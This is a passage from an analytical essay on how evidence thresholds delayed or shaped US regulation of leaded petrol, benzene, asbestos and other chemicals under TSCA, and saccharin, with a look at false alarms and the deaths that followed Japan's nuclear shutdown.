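The public programme was never set up, and Ethyl instead paid for follow-up research run by Kehoe. In *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) explained that since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for the work under the Public Health Service's supervision. Leaded petrol had by then been on sale for five years, and they reported that it had become "practically impossible" to find garage mechanics who had certainly never worked on cars using it. They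 reused the figures for unexposed mechanics from earlier tests, though they had evidence that the old and new measurements were not strictly comparable.

### Four decades without the proof

*Problems in Handling Ethyl Fluid*, a later paper on safety in the industry, stated that ten years of critical investigation had revealed no danger to workmen or the public. In 1959 a committee of the Public Health Service agreed to let refiners add more lead, but regretted that the service had never done the research requested in 1926.

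Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that industry provided virtually all the money for lead research for about fifty years, and that most of it went to Kehoe. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and also directed a university laboratory that Ethyl, DuPont and others supported. Needleman was not neutral, because his 1979 study linking lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores had brought him into conflict with the industry. However, he quotes Kehoe at length from the record of Senate hearings, and the quotations support his account of Kehoe's views.

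Kehoe believed that lead was a natural part of the human body. He had found it in Dayton factory workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead. When critics objected that the factory had contaminated them, he went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too, but they ate from pottery that contained lead. If everyone carries lead, the amount in a city dweller looks normal, and a researcher will look for harm only in people with much more. Joseph Aub of Harvard had disputed the idea that lead was natural in the body at the 1925 conference. He had analysed bones from 26 people after amputations and found no lead in some of them, although chemists of that time could easily miss small amounts.

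Kehoe also treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have. On that view, harm too slight for a doctor to diagnose did not count, which made the threshold in his pledge nearly impossible to meet. In 1966 Senator Edmund Muskie asked him whether other doctors agreed that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning. Kehoe doubted that many were as certain as he was, and added that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

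### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. He kept finding far more lead in his samples than theory predicted, and traced the excess to his chemicals, his water and the air of the room. So he built a laboratory with filtered air, where researchers worked in gowns and masks, and learned to measure lead without contaminating his samples.

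Patterson could then ask how much lead people carried before they began to mine it. He and others examined deep-water tuna, mummies from before the Iron Age, and Greenland ice whose layers they could date. Patterson concluded that modern people carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors, who provided the unexposed comparison group that Kehoe could no longer find among living mechanics. The lead levels Kehoe had called normal were common among modern people but far above the natural level.

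Patterson published the argument in 1965. The journal had asked Kehoe to review the paper, and he recommended publication because it would expose Patterson's faults. According to Patterson, visitors from Ethyl offered him research money on terms that favoured the company, and after he refused he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966, a week after Kehoe testified, Patterson told the senators that natural processes moved about 10,000 tons of lead through the environment each year while industry released millions, and that the body's response to lead rose continuously with the dose.

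His measurements removed the main reason for assuming that exhaust had injured no one. But he had not shown that it had injured any particular person, so anyone who demanded proof of actual harm could still say that the proof was missing.

### A lower threshold

Congress changed the test for restricting fuel additives in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act if an additive's emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency proposed limits on lead in February 1972, taking the view that the law did not require irrefutable evidence. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts how the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly.

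EPA then decided it could not identify exactly how much lead in air was dangerous. It revised its reasoning to count petrol as one contributor to a person's total lead from air, food and old paint. EPA issued the final rule in November 1973, after environmental lawyers won a court order giving it thirty days to decide. The rule required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of all the petrol they produced.

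Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm, which was close to the test Kehoe had offered in 1925. A three-judge panel ruled for the companies two to one in December 1974, but the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in March 1976. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright held that EPA could act on a "significant risk" of harm. He reasoned that a precautionary law is meant to produce action before the injury. He also rejected the demand for one decisive study, because many inconclusive results that point the same way can together justify a conclusion. Four years later, the Supreme Court turned "significant risk" into a threshold that regulators had to meet.

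Even in this opinion, Wright partly accepted Kehoe's baseline. He wrote that everyone had 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, including people in places with almost no lead in the air. By the 1990s the average American child had less than 4 micrograms per decilitre, a nearly equivalent unit.

A national health survey found that average blood lead dropped by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in refiners' use of lead. In 1985 EPA ordered a cut to 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. Needleman puts average blood lead in American children at 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 and 3.6 two decades later. The health rule accounts for only part of the decline, because new cars from 1975 mostly had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, and a separate EPA rule had already required refiners to supply unleaded petrol for them.

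A ban on leaded petrol for American road vehicles took effect in January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

| Date | Leaded petrol in the United States |
|---|---|
| First documented warning | October 1922, Clark's letter |
| Threshold stated | May 1925, Kehoe's pledge |
| Threshold met | November 1973 by EPA's test; the industry still disputed actual harm |
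| Binding rule adopted | November 1973 |
| Rule in force | 1976, once the courts had upheld it; full ban in 1996 |

On these dates, the evidence wait was 48 years and the response lag was under three years, or 22 years if measured to the ban. The short lag is a little misleading. The rule followed because Congress had replaced Kehoe's threshold with a lower one and given an agency the power to apply it, not because anyone had met the original threshold.

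*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, attributes millions of early deaths to leaded fuel, along with reduced intelligence in children and heart and kidney disease in adults. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in the same year that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or two to three points each. The United Nations Environment Programme said in 2021 that ending leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, though this is a rough extrapolation.

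### How much of the wait was ignorance?

Nobody in 1925 could have produced those estimates. Doctors recognised lead poisoning by colic, paralysis and speckled blood cells, and had no way to detect a loss of two or three IQ points across a population. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive with funding from Ethyl, admitted in a private letter that the more he worked with it, the less sure he was whether it was a public hazard. A better-funded, independent committee might well have reached the same verdict in 1926.

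Henderson wanted to reverse the default and keep such substances off the market until somebody proved them harmless. Scientists at the time could not have met that standard either, so his rule would have kept leaded petrol off the market indefinitely. Engines would have used more fuel and produced less power, to a degree that depended on the alternatives Kettering had mentioned.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the later decades. In 1943 two Boston researchers, Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord, reported that 19 of 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning were doing badly at school. This strongly suggested that researchers should study children, but the industry's main studies continued to examine working men. Public researchers could have compared children living near heavy traffic with children far from it, or checked whether Kehoe's Mexican villagers were really unexposed.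 They might still have needed Patterson's methods to get a clear answer, so perhaps the first twenty years of delay were mostly due to ignorance and the next thirty more to who was paying for the research.

The two causes also reinforced each other, because selling the fuel made evidence about its effects harder to gather. Americans bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol in the 27 months before the 1925 suspension. By 1976, about 90 per cent of the country's petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in its air. Each year of sales increased the possible harm and made it harder to find unexposed people for comparison. In the terms of the earlier example, *g* was rising while *q* was falling.

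## Benzene and industrial chemicals under legal evidence thresholds

American regulators set the same workplace limit on benzene twice, in 1978 and in 1987. Courts struck down the first rule because the agency had not shown that the danger was large enough. The second rule survived because the agency had by then shown that it was. Unlike Kehoe's pledge on leaded petrol, this evidence requirement was legally binding. Researchers have estimated how many workers will die because of the delay between the two rules.

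Benzene is a cheap solvent that also occurs in petrol. Doctors have known since 1897 that it damages bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells. Infante reports in *Benzene* that in 1948 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, concluded that the only absolutely safe exposure was zero, and then recommended a limit of "50 ppm or less" (parts of benzene per million parts of air). By the 1970s the legal limit was 10 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour working day.

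### The 1978 limit and the significant-risk test

In 1977 Peter Infante and his colleagues published the first study to follow a group of workers exposed specifically to benzene. The workers had made rubber food wrap in Ohio, mostly at exposures that experts then considered acceptable, and their risk of leukaemia was five to ten times normal. That year the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency order cutting the exposure limit to 1 ppm. An appeals court suspended the order at the request of the American Petroleum Institute (API), so OSHA held hearings and adopted the same limit as a permanent rule in 1978.

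OSHA's policy was to cut exposure to any workplace carcinogen to the lowest feasible level, regardless of how many deaths this would prevent. The American Petroleum Institute argued that no one had shown any extra leukaemia at benzene exposures below 10 ppm. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the benzene rule because OSHA had not shown that it was "reasonably necessary or appropriate".

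The Supreme Court upheld that result by five votes to four in July 1980. Under the lead opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), OSHA must find that a workplace poses a significant risk, and that a new standard would reduce it, before it can adopt the standard. The agency must prove that the risk is more likely than not significant. "Significant risk", Judge Wright's phrase from the leaded petrol case, was now something the regulator had to prove.

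This threshold was moderate. The justices did not require OSHA to wait for deaths, and they said the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket". As an example, they wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2 per cent benzene killed one person in 1,000. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50 per cent, which is the right threshold in Page's formula when a missed hazard and a false alarm would do equal damage. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented and would have upheld the 1 ppm limit because he thought the law required neither a finding of significant risk nor a balancing of costs and benefits, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*.

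The timing of the threshold hurt OSHA more than how high it was. Two years after finishing its rule, the agency learned what it had to prove and had to start over.

### What the extra evidence changed

OSHA now needed to know how the risk of leukaemia varied with dose. *Benzene and leukemia*, a 1987 study by Robert Rinsky and colleagues, re-examined data on the Ohio workers. The researchers compared each worker who had developed leukaemia with ten others from the group, using estimates of how much benzene each had breathed over the years. Their model implied that any cut in the legal limit would give more protection, which contradicted the API's claim that exposures below 10 ppm were harmless.

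OSHA adopted the new rule in September 1987, and it took effect on 10 December. The rule, described in OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), limited exposure to 1 ppm over eight hours and 5 ppm over short periods, and required employers to monitor the air and provide medical checks. The evidence wait, from the Supreme Court's ruling to OSHA's finding, was seven years, and the response lag was only three months. The short lag makes the agency look faster than it was, because it was drafting the rule while it analysed the evidence. In 1986, the D.C. Circuit's *In re United Steelworkers of America*, a benzene case brought by unions, already described benzene's significant health risks as "undisputed".

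The final eight-hour limit was 1 ppm, the same as in 1978. OSHA estimated that exposure at that level over a working lifetime would still cause 10 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, ten times the risk it regarded as significant. It did not set a lower limit because it judged that industry could not afford one. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, had recommended 0.1 ppm.

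In 1978, OSHA could not rule out that benzene was harmless below 10 ppm, and proof that it was would have changed the decision. Once research indicated that benzene was harmful below that level, affordability determined the limit. The added evidence made the rule much easier to defend in court but did little to improve it. *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), a retrospective by industrial hygienists in The Synergist, similarly credits more data and analysis with making the 1987 limit "stand up".

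Nor did the research settle how dangerous 1 ppm is. Infante's history gives three estimates of the risk over a working lifetime.

| Estimate | Diseases counted | Extra deaths per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, 1987 | Leukaemia | 10 |
| Crump, 1994 | Two types of acute leukaemia | 0.02 to 5.1 |
| Infante, 1997 | Leukaemia and lymphoma | 54 |

Infante rejects the lower estimates because a company had removed the records of some workers who died early in the study period. His own figure comes from a different group of workers and covers more diseases. OSHA would probably still be waiting if the law had required scientists to agree on the size of the risk.

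### How many people did the delay kill?

Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, calculated that between 30 and 490 workers would eventually die of leukaemia from benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987.

Nicholson and Landrigan combined benzene exposure figures for 238,000 workers in seven occupational groups with three studies of how leukaemia risk rises with dose. About 9,600 of the workers breathed between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm. The three studies implied 44 to 152 extra leukaemia deaths, presumably per 1,000 workers, from exposure to 10 ppm over a 45-year career. Nicholson and Landrigan assumed that lower or shorter exposures do proportionately less harm, so someone who spent nine years at 5 ppm would run a tenth of the full risk, having breathed half the concentration for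 a fifth of a career.

The highest estimate of risk is about three and a half times the lowest, but the highest estimate of deaths is sixteen times the lowest, so much of the uncertainty must come from who breathed how much benzene and for how long.

The assumption of proportional harm is also open to doubt. *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989) re-examined the exposure records behind the risk estimates. Blood tests from the 1940s fitted poorly with the published exposures but well with a much higher alternative set. If the workers had breathed more benzene than researchers thought, each unit of it had done less harm. The paper also found that risk rose steeply at high doses, and suggested that there might be a threshold dose below which benzene does not cause leukaemia. Such a threshold would reduce the estimated death toll, perhaps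 to very few.

Later research only partly supports this criticism. *Exposure to benzene at work and the risk of leukemia*, a 2010 review that pooled many studies, found a higher risk even among workers with low exposure. But *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality*, which followed the Ohio workers through 1996, found that the added risk fades with time after exposure, so multiplying a lifetime risk by years worked may give the wrong figure. Nicholson and Landrigan also left out deaths from lymphoma and aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. Infante and a colleague made a rival estimate of 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. Their estimate falls within the range, but it relied on OSHA's risk assessment, and Infante's study had prompted the rule.

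Even if the death toll is correct, the evidence threshold did not cause all of the deaths. The 370 workers exposed to more than 10 ppm were already over the existing limit, so a stricter one would have helped them only if OSHA had enforced it. The count also starts in 1978, two years before the Supreme Court stated its test, and includes any time OSHA wasted afterwards. The delay probably killed dozens of people, and may have killed hundreds.

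### Evidence needed to order a test

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to find out which industrial chemicals were dangerous and to control them. Roughly 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and by default companies could keep selling them untested. To order tests, EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and there was substantial exposure to it. EPA also had to show that existing data were inadequate.

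These conditions were circular, because regulators usually learn about risk from toxicity tests and about exposure from measurements.

Fifteen years after the Act passed, EPA had received test results for 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them, according to *Toxic Substances* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reported that by 2006 EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3 per cent. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reported that EPA had banned or limited five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals.

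EPA also asked companies to volunteer data. They agreed to provide it for many of the 2,800 chemicals that the United States made or imported in the largest amounts, but they left out more than 200. Most of the untested chemicals may be harmless, so GAO's counts don't measure how many hazards EPA missed. But EPA cannot identify the harmful ones when so few are tested.

### The asbestos ban of 1989

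Proof of harm was not enough to uphold a rule in court either. Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA banned it from almost all products. Makers and users of asbestos products sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban.

The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to the ban because the 1976 Act required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, as *Asbestos Ban Under Fire* (2025) explains. EPA had compared its ban with doing nothing, but had not worked out the costs and benefits of milder measures such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. EPA therefore needed evidence on each alternative it considered as well as on the hazard. It had failed to meet that test for asbestos after ten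 years, so it had little hope of meeting it for a solvent with a few suggestive studies.

### The 2016 amendments

Congress rewrote much of the Act in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, though EPA must still consider cost when choosing restrictions. EPA now has to review existing chemicals and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. It has up to three and a half years for each review and up to four more to issue a rule.

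These deadlines differ from a backstop date because nothing happens to the chemical if EPA misses them. In 2023 GAO found that EPA had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals since 2016, partly because it struggled to hire staff. Congress reversed the default for some new chemicals, so companies must wait for EPA to determine that they are safe. EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of those reviews on time between 2017 and 2022, and the delays cost manufacturers money.

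EPA can now order tests to complete a review of a chemical without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. But if a company challenges the order in court, EPA must still show with "substantial evidence" that it needs the tests. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit cancelled an order for tests of the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane because EPA had relied partly on material it had not made public, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders* reported that this was the first time a court had interpreted this part of the law.

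EPA completed its first ten risk evaluations by January 2021, and in 2024 it issued rules on five of those chemicals: chrysotile asbestos, methylene chloride, trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride. By GAO's count, EPA had regulated the same number of chemicals in the Act's first 37 years. More reviews are under way, and EPA published further drafts in October 2026.

### The Act in court in 2026

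Methylene chloride is a solvent in paint strippers and many industrial processes. In June 2020, EPA found that it posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). The 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict conditions, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 ppm, compared with OSHA's limit of 25 ppm.

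On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's methylene chloride rule and the risk finding behind it. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) describes two main faults the judges found. EPA had made one finding for the chemical as a whole instead of judging each use separately, and it had assumed, without enough evidence, that workers do not wear protective equipment. EPA may try again, but it must redo both the finding and the rule, more than six years after it made the finding. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026), by three specialists in chemical law, adds that the Act's "substantial evidence" standard is stricter than the one most federal agencies must meet.

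The new asbestos ban fared better, though not because of its evidence. The 2024 rule covers the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos the United States was known to import. EPA told the Fifth Circuit in 2025 that it wanted to reconsider the rule, then dropped that plan within weeks. At the hearing in June 2026, a government lawyer warned that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it was hard to see what it could ban, according to ADAO (2026), a campaign group that wanted a broader ban.

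On 19 November the court dismissed every challenge without considering whether the ban was justified. It held in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026) that neither the industry groups nor the unions and health organisations had properly shown that the rule injured their members. The lawyer Jon Gelman writes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026) that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. It came 35 years after the original ban and does not cover the asbestos already in older buildings.

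The amended Act may change again. In spring 2026 EPA was preparing to exclude from its reviews any uses and exposures it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reported that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners urged the Senate not to weaken the law.

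### Rules that cost more than they save

Defenders of strict evidence requirements reply that high thresholds stop bad rules as well as good ones. The 1991 asbestos case, *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, is good evidence for this. Judge Jerry Smith objected that part of the ban would have cost $23.7 million to save less than a third of one life. The same money could have saved many more people elsewhere. But the court also overturned the ban for products where the case for it was much stronger.

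The benzene ruling is weaker support, because the significant-risk test depends on the size of a danger, not the cost of removing it. Even a cheap rule fails the test if the risk is small. In the 1981 cotton dust case, the U.S. Supreme Court settled a question it had left open a year earlier, holding that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits.

It is hard to say whether the 1978 benzene limit was worth its cost. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, OSHA expected industry to spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million on other expenses in the first year, and $34 million in each later year. That comes to about $730 million over the nine years of delay. Based on Nicholson and Landrigan's range, the cost per leukaemia death avoided would have been between $1.5 million and $24 million, which could be good or poor value. The true cost per death was probably lower, because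 the equipment would have kept protecting workers after 1987.

The significant-risk test has blocked some exposure limits. In 1985 OSHA considered whether to limit dust in mills that press oil from cottonseed. Medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects similar to those of dust in textile mills, where it causes lung disease, but OSHA found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" to justify a limit, according to a Justice Department brief. It still required the mills to give workers medical checks, partly because the experts wanted data to determine the true risk later.

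## Saccharin and other false alarms

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is probably the best single example in favor of waiting for evidence. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban it because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban and ordered more research, and scientists later concluded that the rat results were a poor guide to the risk in people.

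### The ban that Congress stopped

The FDA was following a trigger rule. Under the Delaney clause, part of a 1958 law on food additives, no additive counted as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. Kehoe's promise on leaded petrol had left open what evidence would be enough, but the Delaney clause specified both the evidence and the action it required. Officials could not consider the size of the rats' doses, whether the results applied to people, or whether anyone benefited from the sweetener. They pointed out at the time that they had no choice, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. Canada, where scientists had done the rat studies, announced its own ban the same day.

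The FDA had banned cyclamate, a rival sweetener, in 1969 because of animal studies, so saccharin was the only artificial sweetener left on the American market. In April 1977 the agency softened its plan and offered to let people buy saccharin as tablets or powder, though not in prepared food and drink. The public outcry continued, and in November Congress passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977).

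For 18 months, the Act stopped the FDA from restricting saccharin on the basis of any study it already had. The agency could still have restricted it if a new study had found harm. Congress also asked for two reports, preferably from the National Academy of Sciences. The first, due within a year, was to identify any impurities in commercial saccharin, judge whether they were toxic, and look for health benefits from sugar-free sweeteners. The second, due three months later, was to examine how well scientists could predict human cancers from animal tests and whether food law should weigh risks against benefits.

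This deferral had a research task, a deadline and an expiry date. But Congress did not say what finding would clear or condemn saccharin, and neither report had to determine whether saccharin itself caused cancer in people.

From February 1978, saccharin products had to carry a label saying that they "may be hazardous to your health" and that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. Shops had to display a similar notice. The label let buyers decide for themselves, so a worried customer could avoid saccharin while someone with diabetes went on using it. This was far less disruptive than a ban if saccharin was harmless, but the label protected only the people who heeded it if saccharin did cause cancer.

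The 18-month moratorium expired in May 1979. The U.S. Congress (1980) did not renew it until June of the following year, but the FDA took no action against saccharin in the meantime. Congress kept renewing the moratorium through the 1980s, and the FDA withdrew its proposal in 1991, 14 years after the delay began.

Researchers eventually worked out why rats were different. At high doses, sodium saccharin makes crystals form in rat urine. The crystals injure the bladder lining, and the constant regrowth of cells leads to tumours. Human urine has a different composition, so the crystals do not form. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program took saccharin off the federal list of carcinogens, and that December President Clinton signed a law ending the warning label, as Food Engineering's *Congress clears saccharin* reported. The EPA took even longer to agree that saccharin was not hazardous, according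 to Reason's *Saccharin Saga*.

Congress was partly lucky. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that rats would be the only species affected, and they think the label was justified on the evidence of the time. If saccharin had caused cancer in people as it did in rats, Americans would have spent two decades legally consuming a carcinogen. But waiting made more sense for saccharin than for lead. People could choose not to eat it, and a later ban would have ended the exposure at once, so the harm was unlikely to grow much while researchers worked.

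### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

To find out how common such mistakes are, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called an over-reaction. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They then compared each claim with the scientific evidence, giving priority to reviews by international bodies, and sorted the cases into six groups.

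| Verdict | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The hazard existed, and so did exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but authorities took no action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
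| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Authorities acted and the risk proved unreal | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms concerned corn blight, food irradiation and swine flu. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected blight to destroy much of the corn harvest and arranged for extra planting, but the blight returned in a milder form. Irradiation kills bacteria in food. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no further uses until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had judged the method safe.

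The swine flu alarm was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976 a new flu virus resembling the deadly strain of 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the flu never returned. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

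One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept much of the benefit of waiting for evidence, but vaccination would have started more slowly if the flu came. Several officials considered the idea in a break between sessions and rejected it because people might die while the vaccine was on its way to them. Their fear was reasonable, since in the 1957 pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the big outbreaks began.

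Hansen and Tickner write that more research could not have prevented any of the four mistakes. That claim seems too strong for swine flu. Before the vaccinations began, British researchers had injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four fell ill, with minor symptoms. Six people were too few to show how dangerous the virus was, but a larger trial during a short delay might have done so.

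### What the count can and cannot show

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed hazards, and that fear of them should not prevent precautionary action where it is warranted. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that critics of regulation have called many real dangers false alarms. Most of the 88 cases came from four publications about exaggerated scares, and the list includes ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. To estimate how often precautionary rules were mistaken, rather than how often these critics were right, a researcher would have to start from a list of rules and check how each turned out.

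Some other evidence suggests that genuine false alarms are hard to find. While preparing the first volume of *Late lessons*, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on the unresolved cases. Of the 64 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged real, unresolved or false, four (6 per cent) were false alarms if every unresolved risk proves real, and 36 (56 per cent) were if every one proves harmless. The true figure is probably well inside that range, and some of the unresolved scares may never have led to a rule. A method that requires "high confidence" of safety before it counts a false alarm will leave many cases unresolved, including cyclamate, which the FDA banned more than forty years ago.

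The test for a real risk was easier to pass. Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of checking precaution against its record but objected that the criteria were questionable and labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". He was responding to an earlier version of the work, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Acid rain, for example, counts as real because it had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it does not show whether the alarm was proportionate to the damage. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

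Unregulated alarms are the most awkward category for judging whether waiting is worthwhile. Hansen and Tickner set these cases aside because no authority made a mistake, but some of them are what defenders of waiting have in mind. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies then found no link. A government that had withdrawn it as a precaution would have exposed children to measles without any benefit. Saccharin presents the same problem. The count includes its warning label as a false alarm but leaves out the ban that Congress prevented, which would have been a bigger error.

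Successful precaution can also look like a false alarm later. In the late 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meat, react in the body to form substances that cause cancer. The Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, or a similar chemical, that blocks the reaction. Within a year after a testing programme began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of these substances. Critics later listed nitrites among the great unfounded scares. Testing bacon only after the rule would not have shown whether the rule had removed a danger or there had never been one.

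Researchers can sometimes tell a false alarm from an averted disaster if they know how the harm would occur, as they eventually did with saccharin, or if they can look at places that took no precautions. Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, so American vaccinations cannot explain its absence. Without either kind of evidence, a case usually remains unresolved, which lowers the counts of both false alarms and averted disasters.

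### Sunstein's objection

A rule can also do harm when the hazard is real, because people replace what they give up with something else. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) builds on this point to object to the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all". For example, banning nitrites would reduce one cause of cancer but could bring back botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning that nitrites prevent, so the principle would forbid both allowing nitrites and banning them.

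The objection is sound against the strong form of the precautionary principle, but few governments have adopted it. The Rio version calls only for cost-effective measures, which leaves room to compare one danger with another. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that it makes sense to spend money on preventing a small chance of complete disaster, and that precaution may draw attention to neglected problems. He still thinks these uses don't justify the principle as a general guide.

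A regulator can escape the paralysis by estimating the risks on both sides. In Page's formula, the substitute's harm belongs in *F*, the loss from a false alarm, and it also reduces what the rule gains if the hazard is real. An option that reduces both dangers is better still. Under the rule on bacon, for example, producers cut the cancer-causing substances without losing protection against botulism. Hansen and Tickner therefore want regulators to study the alternatives to a product as closely as its hazards. Sunstein's reasoning doesn't support demanding proof before any rule, since inaction also creates risk.

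### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Economists have measured the harm done by one large precaution. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) asked whether people died because they could no longer afford enough heating.

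The researchers used monthly figures on prices, household spending on electricity, weather and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. The government regulated electricity prices, which rose most in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power, so the increases did not simply reflect local demand. The researchers compared each city with itself in the same month of other years. Households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter, and very cold weather then killed more people than it had when electricity was cheaper. Deaths from hot weather did not rise in the same way.

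Neidell and colleagues estimated that stopping nuclear power caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. They put deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima at 1,232 and cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

The 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from evacuation and radiation together, so the conclusion holds only if people outside those cities also died from higher prices. The cities contain 28 per cent of the population, so the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths. Some of those deaths may have had little to do with the reactors, because oil was expensive in those years. Electricity prices rose by 14 per cent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power.

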